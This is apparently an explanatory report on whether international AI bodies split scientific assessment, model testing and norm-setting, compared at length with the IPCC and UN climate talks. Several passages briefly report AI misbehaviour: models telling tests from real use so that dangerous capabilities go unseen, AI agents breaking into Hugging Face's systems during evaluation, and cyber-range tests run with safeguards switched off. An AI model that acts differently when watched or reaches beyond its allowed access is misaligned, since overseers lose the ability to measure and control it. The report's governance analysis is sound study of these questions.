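# Scientific assessment, model testing and political negotiation on AI: do international bodies divide the work?

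## What are the three jobs, and which bodies are meant to do them?

International AI governance is the work governments do together to understand advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and agree how states and companies should handle it. It has grown quickly since November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Three years later there are two international scientific assessments, a network of government testing institutes, a UN forum and several sets of voluntary principles. Many proposals divide the work into three separate jobs, with scientists assessing the evidence, institutes testing the models and governments agreeing the norms. Climate policy is divided similarly, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviewing the science and governments negotiating under the UN climate convention. It is less clear how far the AI bodies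 keep their jobs separate, since one scientist helps to lead both assessments and a government testing institute supplies staff to one of them.

### The three jobs

Scientific assessment means reviewing and synthesising existing research, without running new tests, to state what researchers know, what they dispute and what nobody knows yet. Technical testing means evaluating AI models or systems and developing the methods for doing so. Norm-setting means agreement among governments on what states or companies should do, in forms ranging from voluntary principles to treaties. It includes political negotiation, in which governments bargain over a text to adopt. Here, a "layer" means one of these jobs together with the bodies responsible for it.

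The line between testing and norm-setting is harder to draw, because both produce written recommendations. Testing includes guidance on how to run an evaluation, while norm-setting includes rules that require a company to run it before releasing a model, or to hold the model back after a bad result.

The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), a review of research on advanced AI that began with the Bletchley summit, shows how a scientific assessment treats the risk that a model could help someone break into computer networks. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found more evidence than a year earlier of AI in real-world cyberattacks. That evidence came from security analyses by AI companies, which indicate that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools in their operations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also warned that models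 now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. All of these findings rest on other people's studies. A minister can learn from the report how good the evidence is and who supplied it, but not what a model released last month can do.

Model testing requires running the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models solved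 it in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do, which may be much more than a member of the public could get them to do.

An agreed rule would be a different kind of document. Governments might, for instance, commit to require a test like AISI's before release, and to keep any model that scores above a certain level away from the general public. They do not appear to have agreed any such international rule for cyber-capable models. The declaration they issued at Bletchley named cybersecurity among the risks at the frontier of AI, but did not set a limit on anyone.

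The closest example comes from a national government. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that capability assessments could take place. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of national security concerns about their cyber capabilities. A government can do this without anyone else's agreement, but it cannot require other governments to do the same.

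### Why separate them?

Scientists who recommend policies may be suspected of choosing evidence to fit them. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, which drew on a workshop of experts in AI and international relations, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that an assessment should address the issues policymakers face without prescribing policy, so that it keeps its scientific credibility and stays out of global politics. Governments can also put pressure on an assessment. The paper notes that critics have accused the IPCC, whose summaries governments approve line by line, of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

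Testers, by contrast, need access to secrets. The first Safety Report process relied on published sources and, as Pouget and colleagues point out, had no way to take in classified or proprietary data, even though companies hold much of the newest information about advanced models. A government institute can work with a model whose safeguards are off and keep the attack details confidential. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute has argued for openness about aims and methods combined with "selective disclosure", in which evaluators withhold such things as cyber datasets and techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards.

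However, scientists cannot review what testers withhold. The institutes have not settled what to share, which AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) lists as an unresolved question.

Evidence cannot settle some choices. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Research can narrow the uncertainty, but which mistake is worse depends on what people value, and countries differ. Ireland's representative on the first report's advisory panel complained that its general tone was excessively negative, and Pouget and colleagues add that many countries care as much about AI's benefits as about its risks. In a democracy, voters can remove a government that gets this trade-off wrong,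 but they cannot remove a panel of professors or a testing laboratory.

These are good arguments for separating the jobs, but weaker ones for isolating scientists from governments. Tony Oweke used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that too much government involvement can compromise the science, while complete isolation can make the findings irrelevant to policymakers. UN members disagreed about this balance when they designed their own scientific panel. The developing countries wanted governments to give some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

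### The bodies

Six bodies or processes matter most here. By their formal jobs, two assess, one tests and three deal in norms.

| Body | Founded | Members | Formal job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | November 2023 (mandate from the Bletchley summit) | Independent writers under Yoshua Bengio; an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations | Assessment: synthesise research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, without policy recommendations |
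| UN Panel (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) | August 2025 | 40 experts, in a personal capacity, for three-year terms | Assessment: one annual report on opportunities, risks and impacts, plus thematic briefs |
| The Network (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) | November 2024 | Institutes or offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US | Testing: build shared methods for measuring and evaluating advanced AI |
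| OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) | 1961; AI principles since 2019 | Member governments, mostly of high-income countries | Norm-setting: non-binding AI principles, including a common definition of an AI system |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | 2023 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU | Norm-setting: voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI; the OECD runs the company reporting framework |
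| Global Dialogue (Global Dialogue on AI Governance) | August 2025; first session July 2026 | UN member states, with companies, civil society and researchers taking part | Norm-setting, loosely: discuss cooperation and share lessons |

The Global Dialogue is only loosely a negotiating body. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created both the Dialogue and the UN Panel, and confined both to non-military AI. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, and two co-chairs write a summary of each session. Unlike a climate conference, it has no power under the resolution to adopt a treaty or any other binding text. The co-chairs of the 2027 session must also consult governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities, which will feed into a later UN review. Governments therefore use the Dialogue to discuss norms, and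 might one day use it to prepare some.

At its launch, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations. "Safety institutes" here means government bodies that evaluate advanced AI, whatever they are now called. An individual institute such as AISI can run a test and publish the result under its own name, as it did with the cyber range. The Network also belongs in the testing layer, but in a more limited sense, because it gives the institutes a place to compare methods and agree on good practice.

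OECD texts are not binding, but their wording can find its way into other bodies' documents. The definition of AI in the UN Panel's first report reflects earlier language from the OECD and the EU's AI Act, according to *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026). Salvaggio objects that each revision has made the people who design and train AI systems less visible. Whether or not that objection is fair, the shared language shows that norm-setters can influence scientific documents as well as the reverse.

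### From Bletchley to late 2026

The G7 finished its Hiroshima principles and code of conduct at the end of October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU backed the UK's plan for a report on the state of the science, and the British and American governments each announced a safety institute. The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, received an interim version of the report. By then, according to TIME, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had announced that the institutes would form a network. The network held its founding meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024.

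In parallel, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, which promised a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, but they did not agree on the terms until 26 August 2025. The first full Safety Report had already appeared in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) records a promise that Britain would keep providing the report's secretariat until participating countries agreed on a long-term international home.

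The Network took its present name in December 2025, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes had already done. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a sharper focus on measurement, with the UK as coordinator.

The second Safety Report came out in February 2026. The UN Panel first met on 3 March and had a preliminary report ready for the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, and its co-chairs are Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, from the Philippines (United Nations, 2026). Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Network also completed its first guidance document for outside evaluators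 in July.

G7 governments also discussed AI that summer, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists child safety, supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents among their topics. On 21 September the UN Panel published its first thematic brief. It was about AI agents that, while OpenAI was evaluating them, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027.

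### Four checks

Four checks, applied to each body in turn, can show whether these bodies divide the work in practice, which a table of formal jobs cannot show.

On paper, the UN Panel's mandate confines it to one job. The UN General Assembly told it to synthesise existing research and to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means informing policy choices without recommending one. The OECD has no comparable limit, and Pouget and colleagues counted it among the plausible hosts for a scientific report on advanced AI.

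A body with a narrow mandate may still exceed it, so its outputs also need to be checked against that mandate. An assessment that tells governments what to do is setting norms, and so is a testing guide that specifies when a company may release a model. Some cases will be hard to classify. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the September brief as suggesting that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. That is a judgement about the world, but it also implies fairly clearly who ought to act.

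The next check is whether each body's work reaches the body that is supposed to use it. A formal channel is only weak evidence of this. The UN Panel must present its annual report at the Global Dialogue, but delegates can hear the report without acting on it. Stronger evidence would be an assessment that cites a test result, or a negotiated text that takes up a scientific finding. The UN resolution does not set up even a formal channel between testers and the Panel, since it does not require any safety institute to share results. This check matters because bodies could pass the other three checks without ever sharing their work, and they would then be running separate projects rather than dividing the labour.

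The last question is independence, meaning whether those who do one job are free of control by those who do another. Control can come through appointments, money, staff or a right to edit, so a clause in a mandate does not guarantee independence. The Safety Report is hard to judge. AISI, a testing body inside the British government, provides its secretariat together with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, but the report's writers had full discretion over the content. Bengio's two chairs are less of a concern here because both belong to the assessment layer. Company influence is a separate but real problem, because four of the UN Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms, by the Council on Foreign Relations' count.

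The plainest statement of political control over testers comes from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute. NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its institute would use the Network's discussions both to promote sound measurement science and to "advocate for U.S. interests".

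## How does the climate split between the IPCC and the UNFCCC work?

People who propose separate layers for AI usually have in mind the division between the IPCC and the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). But the IPCC originally worked on both science and policy. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and the UN General Assembly asked it to recommend responses as well as review the science. Its mandate extended to "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention on climate", as quoted by Hughes in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a paper for the designers of a new panel on drug-resistant infections. One of the IPCC's three original working groups dealt entirely with response strategies. That group's 1990 report covered energy, farming, forests and coasts, as well as how governments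 might pay for a response and what a climate treaty might contain.

Governments took that second job away with UN General Assembly resolution 45/212, *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind*. It set up a single Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, open to every UN member state, to prepare a framework convention. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 21 December 1990, less than four months after the IPCC had finished its first assessment.

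The committee held five sessions between February 1991 and May 1992. Delegates from more than 150 states argued over binding commitments, timetables for cutting carbon dioxide, money, technology and how much more rich countries should do than poor ones, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Establishment of the INC/FCCC*. They adopted the convention in New York on 9 May 1992, and it came into force in 1994.

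Developing countries had reasons to prefer a separate committee. Hughes describes how, in the IPCC's first years, they complained that the panel treated climate change as a technical problem rather than one of development, and that they lacked the staff to participate fully. Bert Bolin, the first chair, conceded that many governments did not trust an assessment made without their own experts and officials. Those countries could argue about money and obligations more easily in a committee of the General Assembly.

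After 1990 the IPCC's task was to give the negotiators scientific and technical advice. According to Hughes, the scientists who lead the panel, along with its secretariat, made it part of their job to mark and defend the boundary between advice and negotiation. The split therefore depends both on a resolution and on officials maintaining it for more than thirty years.

### From outline to approved summary

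The IPCC's sixth assessment ran from 2015 to 2023. It involved more than 700 selected authors and thousands of expert reviewers, and produced about 8,000 pages, according to *Potential futures for the IPCC’s approach to artificial intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026). Three working groups each wrote a report, one on the physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on cutting emissions, and a synthesis report combined them.

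The IPCC's members are 195 governments, whereas the UN Panel on AI consists of individual experts. The governments first decide in plenary to produce a report and approve its outline, and they can already fight over content at this stage. *Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter on the IPCC, describes delegations opposing terms such as "fossil fuel" because oil-producing countries wanted to divert attention from the main causes of warming. Some have also opposed any mention of "nationally determined contributions", the Paris Agreement's name for national climate pledges. The outline still leaves the authors much freedom in how they treat each topic.

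Scientists then draft the chapters. Governments and observer organisations nominate them, and the bureau, a group of experts elected by the governments, selects them. Two convening lead authors run each chapter, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. No author receives a salary for the work. The authors assess published research and do not run new studies as part of the assessment, although Hughes notes that those who find a gap in the literature sometimes collaborate on papers to fill it before the final report.

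IPCC reports go through three rounds of review. Experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the last. Under an older version of the rules, the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication*, experts normally had eight weeks to comment, and the scientists in charge were supposed to avoid government reviews that overlapped with UNFCCC meetings, presumably because many ministries rely on the same few people for both.

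In the last step, governments consent to the report. Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), they "accept" the long chapters, meaning that they agree the text is a balanced account without going through its wording. They "approve" the summary for policymakers, the short document that ministers are most likely to read, by discussing every line and agreeing on it by consensus. Authors attend this session and can refuse changes that the chapters do not support.

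Governments can be blunt when they bargain over the text. When they met in March 2023 to approve the summary of the latest synthesis report, Saudi Arabia resisted a Finnish proposal to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. China tried to remove the finding that carbon pollution must fall by two-thirds in 12 years to hold warming to 1.5 °C from the text, but did not object to keeping the same numbers in a chart. The meeting ended two days late, as Quartz reported.

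Around 120 of the IPCC's 195 member governments attend a typical plenary, and Hughes cites research showing that only about 40 are active in decisions and approvals. This is a weakness in a procedure meant to give every country a stake in the result. It affects developing countries most, since many have no national climate assessment to rely on instead.

In exchange, the procedure offers what Buck and colleagues call a "scientifically authoritative but politically legitimized consensus". Delegates at the climate talks find it awkward to dispute a sentence that their own government approved, though they can still do so.

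### Into the talks

The convention considers scientific findings through its Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA). Its members are governments, not scientists as the name suggests, and it works by consensus. When the IPCC finishes a report, authors present it at an SBSTA session and answer questions. Delegates then negotiate conclusions about it and may draft a decision for the Conference of the Parties (COP), the annual meeting where all the convention's members make decisions.

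None of this obliges a government to act on a finding. The Paris Agreement of 2015 went further by creating the global stocktake, a review every five years of countries' collective progress. IPCC reports enter it as the "best available science", and the result is meant to inform each country's next pledge. Hughes notes that the reports had no formal role of this kind before the agreement. The first stocktake ended in Dubai in December 2023, and the second is due to finish at COP33 in late 2028.

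The negotiators can also ask the IPCC for a special report on a particular question, and they have sometimes done so before there was much science on it.

### The report on 1.5 °C

The best-known case began at the Paris conference in December 2015. Small island states had campaigned for a limit of 1.5 °C, and the agreement committed governments to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5 °C. Researchers had then published far less about a 1.5 °C world than about a 2 °C one. The conference therefore invited the IPCC to produce a special report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming and the emission paths that would keep warming to that level. The IPCC agreed in April 2016.

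Governments approved the summary in October 2018 at the IPCC's 48th session (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025*, 2025). Its authors had found that warming was likely to reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Holding it there with little or no overshoot would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and to reach net zero around 2050. They also compared the effects of 1.5 °C and 2 °C of warming and found, for instance, that coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5 °C and by more than 99% at 2 °C.

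Two months later the report reached the SBSTA at COP24 in Katowice, Poland. The small island states, the EU and many others wanted the text to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. On 8 December the chair could not find consensus, so the session adopted no conclusion on the report. All four objectors belonged to the IPCC, whose members had approved the summary by consensus in October. But the United States had said at the time that its acceptance did not mean it endorsed the findings.

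The conference then compromised. In its closing decision, it welcomed the "timely completion" of the report, praising the IPCC for meeting its deadline without taking a view on the contents, and invited governments to use the report. In June 2019 the SBSTA thanked the scientists and closed the agenda item.

The figures in the summary the IPCC approved in 2018 entered a negotiated text three years later. In the Glasgow Climate Pact of 2021, governments recognised that limiting warming to 1.5 °C requires cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around mid-century. Saudi Arabia and Russia did not block the text. The pact did not bind anyone to make the cuts, and global emissions have not fallen at anything like that rate.

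### Where the climate model mixes the jobs

The IPCC's scientific assessment is not fully separate from the UNFCCC's political negotiations. Hughes calls the member governments "co-producers" of the IPCC's reports, and many of them regard the wording of a summary as an early round of the next negotiation. Companies have seen it that way too. In the first two assessment cycles, industry and environmental groups could speak during line-by-line approval. At a 1995 session, observers noticed dealings between the Global Climate Coalition, a US industry group, and the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations, which appeared to be slowing the meeting down. The IPCC then restricted interventions by such groups.

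Governments also decide when IPCC reports are due, and since 2024 they have been unable to agree on whether the seventh assessment should be ready for the 2028 stocktake. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions after the stocktake, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, suspended that meeting, which was the sixth in a row to end without an agreed timeline.

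The arguments for later dates are reasonable. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports the view that science should not be "politicised" to suit the stocktake, and notes that the IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025, which leaves them less than three years. Countries that want more time also say that developing countries need it to review the drafts. But an expert told Carbon Brief, for its *Q&A* on the standoff, that missing the stocktake would be a "major historical break". The dispute seems slightly odd given the dates Bomzan lists, because under all four timelines discussed in Addis Ababa, only the report on physical science would be out by the time the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. The other two reports could, at best, arrive in time for the ministers.

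The resumed session took place online in the first week of December 2026. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that countries agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timeline again. Skea had said that governments must decide before the end of 2026 if the reports are to appear by the end of 2028, so publication by then now looks unlikely. Governments can therefore affect when scientists' findings are published, even if they cannot change the findings.

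The IPCC has a further job that has little to do with reviewing literature. Its Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories writes the methods by which states count their emissions. The basic calculation is a multiplication:

emissions = activity × emission factor

The activity might be the diesel a country burns, measured in terajoules of energy. The guidelines give a default factor for diesel of 74.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule, so a country that burns 1,000 terajoules reports 74,100 tonnes. Using the default factor is the simplest of three methods, called tiers. A country with better data can use its own factors in the second tier, and detailed models or direct measurements in the third.

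These methods have more legal force than anything in the assessment reports. At the Katowice conference, governments could not agree to welcome the 1.5 °C report, but they adopted rules requiring every party to the Paris Agreement to use the IPCC's 2006 guidelines to account for emissions. Governments that disliked the report's science accepted these rules, perhaps because a common method lets each of them check on the others.

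Accounting rules can also be political, because they determine which activities a state may count in its favour. Once there is an agreed method for counting a form of carbon removal, a government can enter the result in its inventory. In Lima in October 2025, governments approved the outline of a 2027 methodology report on carbon removal and carbon capture. They had to compromise on removal in the oceans, which was referred to a further expert meeting, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30*. In AI, the Network is responsible for writing shared measurement methods. The IPCC does this work alongside scientific assessment, and few people consider that improper.

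No single body does the measuring. States compile their own emissions inventories, and teams of experts under the convention review their methods. Research agencies such as NASA and the UK's Met Office track temperatures, and satellites and ground stations measure the gases in the atmosphere. No climate body corresponds to an AI safety institute, which needs access to a company's product to learn what it can do. Climate policy has managed without one because anybody with instruments can sample the atmosphere, and independent groups can compare their results.

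### The US decision to leave both bodies

On 7 January 2026 President Trump directed US agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the IPCC and the UNFCCC. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the IPCC as a non-UN organisation, although two UN agencies founded it.

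Leaving the UNFCCC works differently from leaving the IPCC, because the convention is a treaty and a member must give a year's notice. The Secretary-General recorded the American notification on 27 February 2026, with effect from 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations depositary notice *United States of America* (2026). In December 2026 the United States is therefore still a party to the convention, though it left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, according to an earlier notice, *United States of America* (2025). Lawyers disagree about whether a president can leave a Senate-approved treaty without going back to the Senate, and the Supreme Court declined to settle the question in 1979.

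The IPCC has no exit procedure. Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part, so a government leaves by no longer attending, nominating authors or paying. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the American exit, the United States has done all three since 2025. In February 2025 it missed a plenary for the first time since the IPCC's foundation. NASA ended its contract for the technical unit that supported the working group on cutting emissions, and abolished the post of the American scientist who co-chairs that group.

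The US withdrawal affects the science and the negotiations differently. The science has held up fairly well. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from US institutions across the three reports now in preparation, and philanthropies and an alliance of American universities have helped pay for their travel. The IPCC's American funding is harder to replace, because the United States has given about $67 million, around 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history. The American government will have no say over the wording of IPCC summaries while it stays away, and after February it can attend climate talks only as an observer. Joanna Depledge, who studies the talks at Cambridge, told Carbon Brief that losing one of the convention's 196 members would not make cooperation collapse.

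Measurement of emissions may suffer most, because outside the convention the United States has no duty to report them. It had already failed to do so in 2025. Robbie Andrew of the Norwegian institute CICERO expects that outside groups can "get pretty close" to the official figures for carbon dioxide, as long as the US government keeps publishing detailed energy data. Other greenhouse gases, and emissions from farming and land use, are much harder to estimate from outside.

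### What is different about AI

The IPCC takes about six or seven years to complete an assessment, and the last one took eight. That pace works for climate science because a good estimate of how much a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet stays valid when a new power station opens. A finding about what AI can do may describe models that their developers have since replaced. For example, one OpenAI model failed AISI's hardest cyber range, but later models completed it. Annual reports come out more often than the IPCC's, but findings about AI can still go out of date within a year.

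IPCC authors work from tens of thousands of published articles, which their critics can also read. AI companies keep some of their evidence to themselves, so outsiders cannot examine it. When a government stops reporting its emissions, as the United States did, researchers can rebuild most of its carbon dioxide total from fuel statistics. If a company stops sharing information about an unreleased model, outsiders have no equivalent statistics from which to work out the model's capabilities. This is the strongest reason for AI governance to have a testing layer, which climate policy never needed.

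Climate negotiators use an agreed method to convert methane and other gases into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which lets them compare emissions from a rice paddy with those from a steelworks. No such unit exists for the danger of an AI model, and the safety institutes are still comparing ways to run a single test.

The IPCC's findings feed into treaty negotiations. Governments set up a negotiating committee within four months of its first assessment, and its reports now inform the global stocktake. Climate also has one main panel and one main convention. On AI, two assessments report to different audiences, and neither feeds into a treaty body, since the Global Dialogue cannot adopt binding texts. Even a finding as clear as the IPCC's 2018 figure of a 45% emissions cut, which countries included in the Glasgow agreement, would have no comparable negotiations to feed into.

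Every country emits greenhouse gases, while a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, control the most advanced AI. In *After Paris*, an essay on what AI summits could learn from climate conferences, Perlo (2025) lists this among the ways the comparison fails, along with the sharper national security rivalry over AI. In principle, agreement is easier when fewer governments have to sign, but each of them then has something close to a veto. The climate convention can carry on without the United States, but a frontier AI agreement without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers.

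By 2001 climate scientists overwhelmingly agreed that humans were warming the planet, whereas prominent AI researchers still dispute whether the worst risks are real. Perlo does not accept this disagreement as a reason to wait, because governments began negotiating on climate well before scientists reached that consensus. The record supports him, since the IPCC's scientists wrote in 1990 that an unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was unlikely for a decade or more, and governments adopted the UNFCCC two years later. However, those governments were working from a single shared assessment that their own officials had helped to approve.

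## Who has proposed dividing the work on AI this way, and what would each body do?

An early plan, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), came from eleven researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. It listed eight jobs that governments might have to do together, from agreeing on the risks of advanced AI to controlling the computing power behind it. It grouped them into four types of institution, two of which resemble the climate bodies.

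A Commission on Frontier AI would do the scientific assessment. Governments would belong to it, but scientists would ideally predominate in its working groups. Ho and colleagues wanted a "clear buffer" between the experts and the policymakers representing their own states, and suggested that the commission follow the IPCC's rule of being relevant to policy without prescribing it. Experts disagreed even about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, and some risks might require action before any harm occurred. Governments would find it hard to prepare together without agreeing on where the technology was heading.

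A separate Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they did. The checks could range from self-reporting by states, as under the Paris Agreement, to inspections of data centres, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's visits to nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues also considered how to get states to join. Members might refuse to import AI from countries that the organisation had not certified, much as states close their airspace to flights from places without international aviation certification.

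This plan has no separate body for testing. An AI Safety Project would give researchers access to advanced models so that they could study dangerous capabilities and develop safeguards, while the rule-making organisation would carry out any evaluations to check compliance. The fourth institution, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would spread access to the technology. The plan probably lacks a testing body because no government had yet founded a safety institute when the paper came out.

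Ho and colleagues had doubts about the commission they proposed. They noted that 234 scientists had drawn on 14,000 papers for a recent IPCC assessment, whereas there was little research on the risks of advanced AI. If governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, the experts would lack a comparably robust field of research to protect them from political pressure. Less formal advisory panels might respond faster.

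Canada and France had announced an AI panel modelled on the IPCC before this paper, in December 2018, according to the United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*. That plan became the Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD later absorbed. Days before the Bletchley summit, a group that included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a panel to assess and validate the evidence on AI safety. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, described the panel as inspired by the IPCC but left out the role that governments play in the IPCC's work. According to Suleyman, in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, computer scientists and researchers would lead the panel instead of diplomats, and it would neither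 do primary research nor propose policies.

### How close should governments be to the scientists?

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by an advisory body that the UN Secretary-General convened in 2023, made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. The panel's 30 to 50 experts, serving in a personal capacity, would report every year on what AI can do and what remains uncertain. Governments would meet twice a year for the dialogue, where they would discuss the panel's reports, compare their national approaches and voluntarily share information about serious incidents. The advisory body compared this arrangement to the relationship between the IPCC and the UN climate conference, but warned against directly replicating any existing panel. A small AI office, reporting to the Secretary-General, would support both the panel and the dialogue.

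The advisory body recommended a "standards exchange" that would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems, and look for gaps. By mid-2024 the main international standards organisations had adopted 117 AI standards, yet terms such as "fairness" and "safety" still had no agreed definitions. Scientists from the panel would sit on the exchange, and the panel's annual report would inform its work. The advisory body did not propose that the UN test models.

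The main argument for putting all this in the UN was representation. The advisory body looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. Only the seven members of the G7 belonged to all of them. The UN could include every country, but the advisory body asked countries to accept little, leaving monitoring, verification and enforcement for a time when the risks might be more acute.

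A month before that report, Pouget and colleagues had argued that one panel could not be both quick and inclusive, and recommended two assessments. The UN's report would cover a wide range of benefits and risks in a cycle of several years, and governments and scientists would write it together, much as they do in the IPCC. Independent academics would write the other report, covering only the risks of advanced AI, at least once a year. Governments might endorse the questions it covered, but the academics would have editorial control.

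The annual report would need a permanent host, and Pouget and colleagues compared three. They rated the Network of safety institutes weak on global inclusiveness because its members were few, mostly wealthy and on good terms with one another. The OECD had long produced annual expert reports, but China was unlikely to join it as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, scored best on independence but had less dependable funding. They advised against the UN as host because the annual report might become entangled with the UN's own political report. The UN could instead request the annual report for its own work under a written agreement. The two bodies might share advisers but should publish on different dates, so that a quarrel over the UN report could not delay the annual one.

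This plan deals with a conflict that the UN advisory body mostly did not address. Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped to write, but they are also more likely to have weakened them. With two reports, governments can help write one and stay out of the other, though they may then quote whichever suits them. The UN ultimately appointed 40 individual experts, so neither of today's assessments gives governments the role in writing that Pouget and colleagues intended.

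Before the UN settled on that arrangement, three Oxford-affiliated scholars, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), proposed combining both processes in a single panel in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. They were responding to a draft UN resolution of March 2025 that would have set up a committee of 20 experts and an advisory committee of 40 individuals. They proposed replacing the 40 individuals with a council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly for three years. The council would approve the list of experts and, each year, the main report. The 15 to 20 experts could have no current ties to government or industry. Four working groups would supply them with material on AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on society, access to it and its uses in development.

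The voting rule is the most original part of the design. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council, or 27 states if all 40 voted, chose to change it. A single government that disagreed could add a footnote but could not hold up a sentence, as it can in the IPCC. Morse and colleagues argued that a panel reporting every year has no time to reach consensus, and that the General Assembly already decides its most important questions by a two-thirds majority. The council would also need a two-thirds vote to approve the whole report, so 14 states could reject it.

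The rule would make obstruction harder, but it would also let 27 governments overrule the experts on science. IPCC authors can refuse a change that their chapters do not support, but Morse and colleagues do not give their experts that right. The working groups would limit the harm somewhat by publishing their own reports every six months without asking the council, so anyone could see what the governments had altered.

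### What would the testers contribute?

Morse and colleagues also proposed giving a safety institute a role in the scientific panel. The UK's institute, AISI, would be vice-chair of the working group on capabilities and risks, on behalf of the other institutes, because it had already organised the Safety Report. Testers would then have helped lead the assessment.

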